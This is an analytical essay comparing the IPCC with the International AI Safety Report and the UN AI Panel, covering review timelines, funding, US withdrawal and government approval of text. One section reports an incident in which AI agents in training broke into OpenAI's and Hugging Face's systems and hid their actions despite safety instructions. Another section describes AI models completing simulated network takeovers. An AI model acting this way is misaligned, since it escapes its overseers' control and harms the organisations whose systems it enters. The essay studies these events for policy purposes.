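Other intervals do not depend on choosing a first warning. The IPCC first met 17 months after governments agreed in principle to create it (June 1987 to November 1988), and the UN AI Panel also first met 17 months after such an agreement (September 2024 to March 2026). Governments were no quicker the second time, even though they had the IPCC as a model.

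The AI report took somewhat less time to write. The IPCC needed about 21 months from its first session to its first report, and Bengio's team needed 15 from the agreement at Bletchley to the first full edition. Getting from Villach to the IPCC's report took 43 months longer than getting from Bletchley to the AI report, mostly because 37 months passed between Villach and the IPCC's first session. Agrawala considers up to 20 of those 37 months avoidable.

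## Can a yearly assessment be as reliable as one that takes six years?

A yearly assessment is probably more reliable than a slow one on what AI systems can do, because a slow one would be out of date before anyone read it. It is less reliable on questions such as AI's effect on jobs, where studies conflict and someone has to work out why. Outside review catches mistakes, but it also takes time, during which statements that were correct can become outdated.

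### What the IPCC does with its time

Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years, compared with three years for the UN's biodiversity panel. No single report takes that long, because a cycle includes three main reports, a synthesis and several special reports on narrower subjects. The 2021 report on the physical science took just over three years from the first author meeting in June 2018.

Governments begin by agreeing on what a report should cover, electing the scientists who will lead it and nominating authors. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, 194 governments take part and more than a thousand scientists volunteer. The authors then write three drafts for comment, and government delegates approve the summary at the end. For the 2021 science report, the IPCC counted these comments:

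| Draft | Review period | Who commented | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | April–June 2019 | 750 experts | 23,462 |
| Second | March–June 2020 | 1,279 experts, and governments | 51,387 |
| Final | May–June 2021 | Governments | 3,158 |

The first review round lasted eight weeks, and the IPCC extended the second because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The other two main reports of that cycle drew 62,418 and 59,212 comments, bringing the total for all three to almost 200,000. Authors have to record a reply to every comment, and each chapter has review editors who check that the authors have dealt with the comments properly. Reviews were already large in the 1990s, when about 700 experts from 58 countries reviewed the drafts of Working Group II's 1995 report.

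The IPCC also sets a cut-off date for new research so that authors and reviewers work from the same evidence. The 2021 science report covered only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021, a little over six months before the report was published.

The IPCC has worked faster when governments needed it to. It finished its first report 21 months after its first session and, according to Agrawala, produced an update in 1992 for the Earth Summit negotiations. The long cycle is therefore partly a choice, and governments have been arguing over the timetable for the next reports.

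### How much review do the AI reports get?

The second International AI Safety Report had many reviewers but little time. Bengio and colleagues planned it from February to July 2025 and published it on 3 February 2026, so most of the writing, review and revision had to fit into the six months or so in between.

Besides the government nominees and the 18 companies, the reviewers included 24 senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and about 70 researchers who commented informally. That is a respectable number for a text of about 150 pages, excluding references. The IPCC's 2021 science report, by comparison, has well over 2,000 pages.

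The bigger difference is that IPCC authors have to answer every review comment, whereas Bengio's team considers comments and makes changes "where appropriate". A reviewer who spots a mistake in the AI report therefore has less assurance that somebody will deal with it.

The two key updates in late 2025 came out 41 days apart. Unless the writers prepared them in parallel, reviewers of the second must have had much less than the eight weeks the IPCC allows for review.

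The UN AI Panel had even less time. It published its preliminary report 17 weeks after its first meeting, and its members wrote the text in about a month and a half. The report still contains some mistakes that a careful outside reader would probably have caught, including the two conflicting figures for new American jobs.

The report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also describes the same productivity forecast in two different ways. The main text gives 1.2% a year as the median forecast of what AI will contribute to American productivity growth by 2030, while a footnote gives 1.2% as the forecast for productivity growth as a whole. These are different quantities, because productivity also grows for reasons unrelated to AI.

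The panel is fairly candid about these limits, calling the report a snapshot that will need revision and promising to update it during the year. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, was less careful. On the report's UN web page, he describes the facts about AI's unequal benefits as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". Independent experts wrote the report, but that does not mean other experts checked it.

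The panel's thematic briefs are meant to be even quicker than its annual reports, and Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny. Oweke wrote this in June, before the first brief, so it describes the panel's setup rather than any actual brief.

### How a correct statement went out of date

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but "cannot yet execute them autonomously". They had good reason to say so, because in long attacks the systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors without help. In a case an AI developer reported in November 2025, attackers used AI for 80–90% of the work of breaking in, but people still made the critical decisions.

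Two months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a test called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. In later AISI tests, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

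AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Shanklin reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

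These are still simulations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so the results do not show that the same models could break into a well-defended company. But the weaknesses that Bengio's team had described, such as losing track during a long attack, no longer prevented a model from finishing one.

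The February statement was a fair summary of evidence published before December 2025, but by April it was doubtful. With the IPCC's six-month gap between evidence cut-off and publication, the same statement would have come out in June, by which time it was out of date, so more review would have made it less accurate on the day it appeared.

AISI's own forecasts show how quickly such statements go out of date. The institute measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 8 months, which would make it almost three times as long after a year. In February 2026 it changed the estimate to 4.7 months, which would make it almost six times as long. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding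 past earlier projections*, the next models then exceeded even the faster trend.

### The September brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, came out on 21 September, less than three months after the incident it dealt with had ended.

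The panel based its brief on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and said it would post updates at the same address, with earlier versions listed below. Readers can easily find corrections, but journalists and diplomats were always going to read the first version.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can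 produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, and said that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It made no recommendations, but reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar problems.

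This seems a sensible limit for a fast publication. Experts can establish the main facts of one incident in a few weeks if the companies cooperate, but several more years of review would not have produced a reliable probability of catastrophe. The press release is less restrained. Its conclusion that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is a lot to infer from one incident, even with other research behind it.

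The brief's definition of loss of control is also looser than the one in the February report. Bengio and colleagues reserved the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. In September the panel applied it to any situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. People stopped the incident, so it was not a loss of control by the February definition, though it arguably was by the September one. Bengio chairs the body behind the February report and co-chairs the panel, so readers could easily assume that the term means the same in both documents and conclude that the danger had grown more than it had.

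Within about two weeks, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery about its model. In their view, the agents did what anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They wanted the panel to focus on the company's legal liability.

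They also objected to the way the panel read the agents' written notes. The brief warns that words such as "goal" and "try" are only shorthand for observable behaviour, but then describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group. The critics are right that this wording overstates what the notes can show. Reviewers with more time might well have caught it.

Tucker and colleagues are less convincing on the main issue. The panel did identify poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and it discussed liability. A company can be at fault for training an agent badly, so the two explanations are compatible. The dispute is mostly about what the incident means and who should be held responsible, so extra months of checking would probably not have settled it.

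### Why climate findings last longer

The 1979 estimate of 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide was still the IPCC's range in 2013. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C. A government using a six-year-old climate report would have missed some detail but not been badly misled about the size of the problem.

One reason is the length of the records. Agrawala dates the start of carbon dioxide monitoring in Antarctica and Hawaii to the late 1950s, so another six years of data adds only about a tenth to the series. AISI's February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time covered a trend that began in late 2024, little more than a year earlier, so a few new models were enough to change it.

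Climate scientists also share methods. Dozens of modelling groups run the same experiments with the same assumptions about future emissions and compare the results. When the results differ, scientists can trace the difference to something specific, such as how each model represents clouds. IPCC reports use a common scale for uncertainty, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%.

AI has no equivalent for most of the questions that worry governments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current methods. The EU's code of practice tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk-modelling methods but does not define them.

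The method used to assess the risks of nuclear power may be hard to apply to AI. In a 1975 study of American reactors, engineers started with a disaster such as core damage and worked backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They estimated the probability of each failure and combined these into a probability for the disaster. This works when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a machine might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose AI system, which does many kinds of task in settings its developers never planned for.

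Jackson and colleagues compare two alternatives. In one, analysts describe particular scenarios, such as a criminal using AI to attack a hospital, and estimate the likelihood and harm of each step. In the other, they use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts can update the network when a new test result or incident is reported, but experts must still supply many of the initial probabilities, and they find it hard to calibrate them well. The study covers only catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, so its findings have little bearing on forecasts of jobs or growth.

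The economic forecasts that the UN panel cites range from a very small gain to a tenfold rise in output, with a middle group in which AI adds 5–7% to the economy over ten years. Reviewers can check that the panel has reported these numbers correctly, but they can't tell which forecast is right. More time would help only if researchers used it to collect better data.

### Acting too early or too late

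Both AI assessments describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues warn against both acting too early and waiting too long. The UN panel emphasizes the risk of waiting more, because by the time good evidence exists "it might be too late" to use it.

The panel also suggests ways to ease the dilemma. Companies could track how their systems behave after release, and more of them could report serious incidents, as makers of high-risk systems will have to do in the EU. Governments would then get evidence sooner, and no one would have to lower the standard of proof. The panel could hardly have written its September brief, for example, without the companies' disclosures.

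The IPCC's experience suggests that mistakes in an assessment can do serious harm, which weakens the argument for speed. In its 2007 report, Working Group II wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date had no proper scientific basis. The claim was a small part of a volume of almost 1,000 pages, but when the error became widely known in early 2010, critics used it to question the whole organisation. The science academies that then reviewed the IPCC's procedures found that the IPCC had not dealt adequately with reviewers' comments on the passage.

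The glacier mistake is a reason not to rush, but it also shows that a long review can fail. The mistake stood for almost three years before the IPCC expressed regret. A yearly report gives its writers an early chance to correct a mistake, although a correction usually gets less attention than the original claim. A similar mistake would also be a greater threat to the UN panel than it was to the IPCC. By 2007 the IPCC had been working for almost two decades, whereas the UN panel is little more than a year old and the United States voted against appointing its members.

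Underestimates are less embarrassing but can do as much harm. A government that read in February that AI could not carry out a cyberattack by itself, and planned its defences for the next few years on that basis, would have been badly prepared by December. Few people would blame the report, because the statement was true at the time. For AI's capabilities, waiting seems riskier than making an early mistake, provided that writers date their claims and correct them openly. For claims about wages or children's development, where the evidence already takes years to collect, a few extra months of outside review would add little delay.

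Speed should make the AI assessments more relevant than a six-year cycle would, but also lead to more frequent corrections. When the UN panel publishes its next annual report, due in May 2027, readers can check which claims from the July 2026 report have changed, and whether events overtook them or they were wrong from the start. If events overtook nearly all of them, the panel has lost little by moving fast. If there are many more errors like the productivity figure, or if a government cites one as a reason to ignore the panel, the time saved was probably not worth it.

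## Who sponsors the assessments, and what does that change?

Sponsors probably affect whether an assessment survives more than they affect what it says. The IPCC can ask 195 governments for money, so it survived when American payments suddenly stopped in 2017, but those governments can also block its budget. The International AI Safety Report relies mainly on Britain, so it is simple to run, but one government could easily end it. The UN AI Panel has wider formal backing than the British-led report but no dedicated budget.

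| Assessment | Sponsor | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Villach conference, 1985 | WMO, UNEP and ICSU | UNEP paid for most of the SCOPE 29 book |
| AGGG, from 1986 | WMO, UNEP and ICSU | No budget; a private foundation paid for the 1987 workshops |
| IPCC, from 1988 | WMO and UNEP | Voluntary contributions; a small secretariat in Geneva and support units that governments help to fund |
| International AI Safety Report, from 2023 | British government | Secretariat shared by the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila |
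| UN AI Panel, from 2025 | UN General Assembly | The UN's "existing resources" and voluntary gifts; support from several UN bodies |

One of Villach's sponsors, ICSU, was a non-governmental organization, and the American Institute of Physics notes that it often saw matters differently from WMO. Neither AI assessment has such a sponsor. Governments set up both and rely on written rules to keep the scientists independent.

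### How the IPCC pays its way

WMO and UNEP jointly hold the IPCC's trust fund and run it under WMO's financial rules, according to the IPCC's financial procedures. The fund depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions from member governments. The IPCC says it depends on them entirely, but the donor list in IPCC (2025) also includes WMO, the secretariat of the UN climate treaty and a family foundation.

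The sums are small because the authors are unpaid and others pay for much of the staff. WMO and UNEP provide the two senior posts in the secretariat. A dozen governments, including those of China, Malaysia, Norway and the United States, have supported the units that help the scientists who lead each working group. Most of the trust fund's money pays for people from developing countries and former communist economies to travel to meetings, at a standard cost of 4,000 Swiss francs (CHF) a journey.

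Even so, the fund is shrinking. In 2025 the IPCC spent CHF 6.9 million and received CHF 3.8 million, according to IPCC (2026). If contributions stay at that level and spending follows the plan, the money will run out by the end of 2028, about a year before the final report of the current cycle is due. To finish the cycle and keep CHF 5 million for an orderly closure, the IPCC needs at least CHF 5.8 million a year, or 52% more than it received in 2025.

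A single donor can make a large difference to the fund's income. The EU gave CHF 3.1 million in 2023 and about CHF 40,000 in 2024. Its 2023 contribution was nearly as much as all donors gave in 2025. WMO has also started charging the fund CHF 300,000 a year for administrative work it used to do for free.

Governments that give the IPCC more money don't get more say, because it works by consensus. A country that gives little can still delay the use of other countries' contributions. By mid-2025, for example, China had given about CHF 285,000 in cash since the fund began, less than Germany gave in 2024 alone.

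In 2026 several countries came close to doing so. Basu (2026) explains in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries wanted the three main reports by 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya wanted longer, and argued that haste would harm the science and make it harder for some countries to take part. Each proposed budget implied a timetable, so governments that disliked the timetable objected to the budget.

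The IPCC still had money in the bank, but its secretariat may not spend it without an agreed budget, as a Chilean delegate, Fabrice Lambert, explained in comments quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the dispute. Governments reached a deal on 4 December, less than a month before the deadline, and put off the timetable again. The deal came after China changed its position, according to *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*, an AFP report in La Nación that puts the 2027 budget at about CHF 10 million ($11.7 million).

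That is close to the CHF 9.8 million the secretariat had projected for a normal year, although Carbon Brief calls the budget "partial", which may describe the activities governments have approved more than the total. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's science group, said work could continue "but under very difficult conditions" (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

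Governments struck the deal at an online meeting, although more than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to attend. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part. Moving meetings online is one of the main savings in the secretariat's plans for a funding shortage. Under the harshest plan, every meeting would be virtual from 2027 and the reports would not be translated.

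An underfunded IPCC could keep its scientific credibility and still lose legitimacy, because cuts would first affect the countries whose distrust of earlier assessments had persuaded Bolin that a global panel was necessary.

### One government behind the International AI Safety Report

Bengio's team depends on Britain's continued interest rather than on a budget agreed by 195 governments. According to Pouget and colleagues, the report's first mandate lasted only a year, which implied that later editions might look different. They thought Britain might have to keep sponsoring the report until another organisation was ready. Britain has continued, and its science department published the second edition as publication 2026/001, according to AI Governance Tracker's *DSIT publishes International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.)*.

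Britain's support has mattered because the report has lost prominence at the summits it was written for. The report was one of the main results of the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley, and Bengio's team presented the interim version at the next meeting, the "AI Seoul Summit". France then hosted the "AI Action Summit" and India the "AI Impact Summit", and both hosts gave much more attention to AI's economic benefits.

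The first full edition of the report was prepared for the Paris summit, but Britain, the report's sponsor, did not sign the summit's final statement, and neither did the United States. Before the Delhi summit, the chair's office said only that the second edition's findings would "inform discussions" there (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). At Delhi, Guterres instead promoted the UN's own new panel. He said the UN was putting science at the centre of cooperation on AI and that this "starts with" the panel, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site.

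The summits also grew to include more countries than the report does. India's technology minister hoped that more than 80 countries would endorse the Delhi declaration, but only 29 had nominated anyone to the report's advisory panel, because the rules limit national nominations to countries invited to Bletchley. A government that joined the summits later has no formal part in the report, and so has less reason to treat the findings as its own.

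Still, it probably helped that Britain kept the secretariat when the summits moved to other countries. If each host had taken over the report, France or India could have changed its subject or dropped it. The British arrangement is meant to be temporary, but Pouget and colleagues considered several possible successors, and each has a weakness. The network of national AI safety institutes was the obvious choice but had an uncertain future. The OECD has done similar work well, but many countries are not members. The International Science Council, ICSU's successor, is less politically contentious but has weaker funding.

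### What the UN provides

When the General Assembly created the UN AI Panel, it asked Guterres to support the panel from "existing resources", which means without new money from the regular budget, but it also allowed voluntary donations. On the day the Assembly appointed the members, Spain offered help in kind by volunteering to host their first in-person meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

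Governments also argued over how close the panel should be to its sponsor. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, which they saw mainly as a threat to the science. This reverses the usual view of the IPCC, in which government involvement gives poorer countries confidence in the results.

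Both sides wanted to limit the UN's own role. Oweke writes that UN bodies compete for responsibility over AI because donors are giving less, and that some lobby governments to strengthen their own position at the expense of other UN bodies. Governments therefore limited the UN to administrative and logistical help. They called on a group of UN bodies that work on AI to provide it, rather than the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone.

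Sharing the work makes it harder for any one office to steer the panel, but it also leaves no single office with a strong reason to find money for it. The panel's 40 part-time members want to publish a yearly report, several briefs and timely corrections, and they will need a good deal of staff work to do so.

### The United States withdraws

The United States helped design the IPCC, partly to keep climate assessment under government control. By the mid-2000s it was the panel's largest donor, but in 2017 the first Trump administration stopped paying. According to meeting documents cited in Climate Home News' *EU and others to fill UN climate science funding gap*, the panel's reserves would run out by the end of that year, with debts of more than $25 million by 2022 if nobody filled the gap.

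Other governments filled the gap. The Netherlands promised to double its contribution, according to an opinion article on Common Dreams (2017), and France's payment rose from about CHF 175,000 in 2017 to CHF 5.5 million in 2018. The United States later resumed giving money, including some in 2023 and 2024 for one working group's support unit. The fund had been heading for bankruptcy, but at the start of 2025 it held CHF 17.8 million.

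In 2017 the first Trump administration withheld money from the IPCC but kept the US seat. The second announced in a White House memorandum on 7 January 2026 that the United States would leave both the IPCC and the UN climate treaty, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal. American officials had traditionally helped to review and approve the IPCC's summaries, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, so by withdrawing the United States gave up its chance to object to the wording.

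The United States retreated from the AI assessments over almost the same weeks. It had backed the first International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when the report came out on 3 February 2026, and it nominated nobody to the report's advisory panel. On 12 February it voted against the membership of the UN AI Panel, which it had allowed the General Assembly to create without a vote in August 2025.

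At the UN, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way", according to AP. Her second complaint has some merit, since the UN published the names but little about why it chose those 40 over the other applicants.

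Lovelace added that the administration would work with "like-minded nations" on AI. But American officials also declined to support the International AI Safety Report, which comes from a close ally, and most of the governments that nominate its advisers are friendly to the United States. Their objection therefore cannot be only to the UN. China's involvement in both assessments may be part of the reason, but China was also involved in the first Safety Report, which the United States supported under an earlier administration, so the change of president explains the timing better.

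### Does losing the United States weaken the panel or free it?

The United States' rejection of the panel arguably weakens it. The country has most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and most of the companies that build the leading models are subject to American law. A warning about those models is of limited use if the one government that can inspect the companies directly has rejected the panel that issued it.

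Oppenheimer, once part of the activist circle around the AGGG, told E&E News that the IPCC had been "singularly successful" in winning the trust of all governments, so that they could negotiate from the same science. If the United States does not accept the AI panel's evidence, governments may have to argue about the evidence and the policy at the same time.

The opposite view is that an assessment without the leading power is freer to be blunt, because an absent government cannot soften the wording. The IPCC's early history offers some support for this, since American officials led the policy group and played down the urgency.

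This second argument is much stronger for the IPCC than for AI. Governments do not approve the text of either AI assessment, so the United States had no veto to give up. Losing the United States as a powerful reader has therefore given the AI assessments very little extra freedom.

American membership never guaranteed influence, though. The United States took part in the IPCC for more than 35 years, helped to approve its summaries, and then left. The worst threat to the IPCC's work in 2026 came from governments that stayed and disagreed about the timetable. If the United States had reluctantly joined the AI panel's supporters, it might have used its influence over money and procedure to slow the panel's work.

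### Companies hold much of the evidence

American companies have stayed involved where their government has not. Several leading developers reviewed a draft of the second International AI Safety Report, and four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Those four must be citizens of other countries, since AP identifies the panel's two Americans as a professor at the University of Minnesota and a retired professor from the University of Colorado.

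The panel's four members from industry cannot outvote the other 36, and they know things that academics may not. Excluding everyone from industry would make the panel easier to defend but less well informed, because the expertise has moved to companies. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* reports that 42% of people with new AI doctorates stayed in academia in 2011, but by 2022 fewer than 20% did and more than 70% went to companies. Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, while universities produced 15.

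Companies influence the evidence before any panel sees it, which is the more serious problem. The same essay cites a review of major developers that found they published almost nothing about their systems' effects on society. Oweke adds that companies pay for much of AI research, which favours commercial uses over the study of social consequences, and that some of the firms employing panel members have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research. Both AI assessments review existing studies, so they have the same gaps however independent their authors are. An employee of one of the firms might know about an unpublished result but be unable to mention it.

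Fossil-fuel companies never had this kind of hold over climate science. The IPCC relies mostly on public and academic research, and its basic evidence comes from weather services, satellites and university laboratories. A few oil company scientists did become IPCC authors, but the industry mostly worked from outside, by lobbying governments and attacking the reports. After the 1995 report, the Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal and car companies, among others, accused the scientists of improperly changing a chapter. The accusation did a lot of damage, but other researchers could check the chapter's conclusions against published data.

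An AI company that dislikes a finding can more easily withhold the test results that would support it. So far companies have been more cooperative than that comparison suggests. For example, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the 2026 break-in by AI agents. But much of this disclosure is voluntary, and companies could stop when a finding threatens their sales or exposes them to a lawsuit. No sponsor of either assessment can make them continue. The EU's rules on reporting serious incidents may improve future assessments more than additional money would.

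### Which assessments are likely to last?

Judging by the climate record, having many sponsors is the best protection against losing one. The AGGG had three distinguished sponsors but no regular income, and it faded away within about four years. The IPCC survived the loss of American money in 2017 because other governments were willing to replace it. Replacing lost funding may be harder now because the gap is larger and donors are giving less.

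Of the current assessments, the International AI Safety Report is the most vulnerable to losing its sponsor. A British government looking for savings, or for better relations with Washington, could end its support without asking anyone. Mila might keep part of the staff together, but the report would lose its official standing with governments, the main thing that distinguishes it from a good academic review. The cheapest way to reduce this risk would be for two or three other governments to share the cost before Britain wants to leave.

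The UN AI Panel is harder to abolish, because the General Assembly, where 117 countries voted for the panel's members, would have to decide to do it. The panel could more easily survive but be weakened, with fewer briefs and too few staff to check its yearly report. The Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms in 2027, when a regular budget would probably help it more than a broader mandate.

Governments are also more likely to use an assessment they helped to set up. That favours the UN panel in developing countries, which had little part in the British-led report, and the British-led report in the 29 countries that advise on it. The US government officially sponsors neither. American policymakers can still read and use the findings, but for now the assessments can best influence American companies through other governments whose markets those companies need.

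## Should governments approve the text?

The IPCC's member governments approve its summaries sentence by sentence. Governments find it harder to disown findings they have approved, but approval also lets a few of them weaken or delete findings. For a yearly report on AI, this process would probably do more harm than good. Governments have no such power over either AI assessment, although in 2025 developing countries asked for the UN AI Panel to have a plenary of governments like the IPCC's.

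### How line-by-line approval works

Governments "accept" the full IPCC report, which means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through it line by line (IPCC, 2018). They "approve" the much shorter summary for policymakers, which means that they agree on every sentence. Governments approved the summaries of the first report in 1990, but according to Agrawala the IPCC did not make line-by-line approval a formal rule until June 1993.

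The scientists who lead a working group chair its approval meeting. Government delegates negotiate the wording, some of the report's authors attend to advise them, and environmental and industry groups may observe. Governments have commented on earlier drafts, but they often receive the final one only a day or even an hour before the meeting opens, according to *Politics of approval*, a study of how the IPCC writes its reports.

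Delegates go through the summary one sentence at a time. They propose changes, and the authors tell them whether the full report supports the new wording. The authors may refuse a change that contradicts the full report. They have much less power to keep a sentence that is accurate but unwelcome, because leaving it out does not contradict the report.

When delegates cannot agree on a sentence, the chair usually asks a smaller group to find wording everyone can accept. If that fails, the summary generally omits the sentence, although the evidence behind it stays in the full report. Under the IPCC's written rules, governments that still disagree can explain their views and have them recorded, so no single government has a formal veto. In practice, though, delegates try very hard to reach consensus, and Agrawala found that it was usually just one or two governments that stalled a summary or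 diluted its conclusions.

The authors cannot settle many of these arguments with evidence. Developing countries want a summary to stress that rich countries produced most past emissions, while rich countries want it to stress that developing countries will produce most future ones, and both statements can be true. Small island states push for stronger warnings, and oil exporters push for more text on uncertainty and on gases other than carbon dioxide.

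The meetings can also be chaotic. Agrawala quotes a British diplomat's account of the 1990 session in Sundsvall, Sweden, which ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium.

### "Appreciable" or "discernible"?

In November 1995 delegates met in Madrid to approve the science summary of the IPCC's second report. The hardest sentence to agree on was about whether people had already changed the climate. Some scientists wanted to write that the balance of evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait thought the draft conclusions were too strong. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway report that one participant remembered the drafting group trying about 28 words before Bolin suggested "discernible". The delegates approved the wording "discernible human influence on global climate".

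The new word was weaker but arguably more accurate. An appreciable influence is large enough to matter, whereas a discernible one is only large enough to distinguish from natural variation. The underlying chapter was mainly about detecting a human influence, and the size of that influence was much less certain. The main claim survived, and oil-exporting governments had now agreed to it.

The approved wording also became stronger over time. In 2021 governments used the same procedure to approve a statement calling it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet.

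The greater damage came afterwards, when the authors revised the chapter to address the comments they had received and make it consistent with the summary. The Global Climate Coalition then accused them of changing it improperly. If governments had not been negotiating the summary, the scientists would have had less late rewriting to do, and their critics would have had less to attack.

### What governments cut in 2014

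The second case went worse for the authors. In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on reducing emissions. The draft had figures that divided emissions by countries' income group. In the underlying data, most of the growth since 2000 came from upper-middle-income countries, a World Bank category that then included China.

Several developing countries objected to the income groups. Governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and the existing climate treaty divided countries into developed and developing, with heavier duties for the developed ones. Governments might have used a summary that sorted countries by income to argue for changing that division. Delegates could not agree on how to present the figures, so they took them out.

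The approved summary instead breaks down the growth by economic sector. Annual emissions rose by the equivalent of 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2010, and energy supply accounted for 47% of the increase, industry for 30%, transport for 11% and buildings for 3%. These numbers are correct, but a reader can't learn from them which countries' emissions were growing.

Governments also cut the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter it was based on, wrote afterwards that they had removed almost three-quarters of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. He thought the delegates were mostly behaving reasonably, since many were also climate negotiators and did not want to approve anything another country might quote against them.

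The full report kept the material deleted from the summary, so officials could still find it there. But far more people read the summary, which is why governments cared about it.

*Governmental approval*, a chapter on the procedure, quotes John Houghton, who had led the IPCC's science group, as claiming in 2007 that governments had made no changes "for political or ideological reasons". Social scientists have increasingly disputed such claims, and this one is hard to reconcile with what happened in Berlin. Houghton's defence better supports the claim that governments have not forced authors to approve falsehoods.

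### Who decides what in each assessment

Besides approving the text, IPCC governments approve the outline, nominate authors, elect the scientists who lead the work, review drafts and agree on all spending, as Hughes explains in *Governments*. The two AI assessments leave much more to the experts.

| Decision | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments approve the outline | The chair decides | The General Assembly set a broad mandate; the panel chooses topics |
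| Authors | Elected scientists choose, largely from government nominees | The chair appoints them | The Secretary-General recommends them; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Comments on drafts | Experts and all member governments | Government nominees, companies, civil society and researchers | Mainly the panel's own members |
| Final wording | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers decide | The panel's members decide |
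| Dissent | Governments can have their views recorded | Advisory panel members can add a note | Members can have their disagreement stated in the report |

The UN panel differs from the others because governments had a lot of influence over its membership and almost none over its text. They chose its members by vote but had no formal right to comment on the preliminary report before publication. At a meeting with the co-chairs on 19 June 2026, less than two weeks before the release, South Korea's delegate was still asking that governments see the report ahead of the Global Dialogue, according to an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

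The members had to invent their own way of handling dissent. Bengio told governments at the same meeting that the panel had worried about one member holding up the whole report. So at the end, each member could read the complete text and either sign off on it or refuse, and the report would state any refusal. Nobody refused. Bengio said this procedure meant that no member could veto the majority's view.

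That answers part of a complaint Tucker and colleagues made in July, that it was unclear whether governments filtered the panel's text as they do the IPCC's. The resolution gives governments no right to do so. But a procedure that a co-chair describes at a meeting is weaker protection than a published rule. Oweke points out that a plenary of governments decides the rules of procedure at the IPCC and the UN's biodiversity panel. The resolution on the AI panel did not settle how that panel would get its rules.

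### How the UN panel became independent

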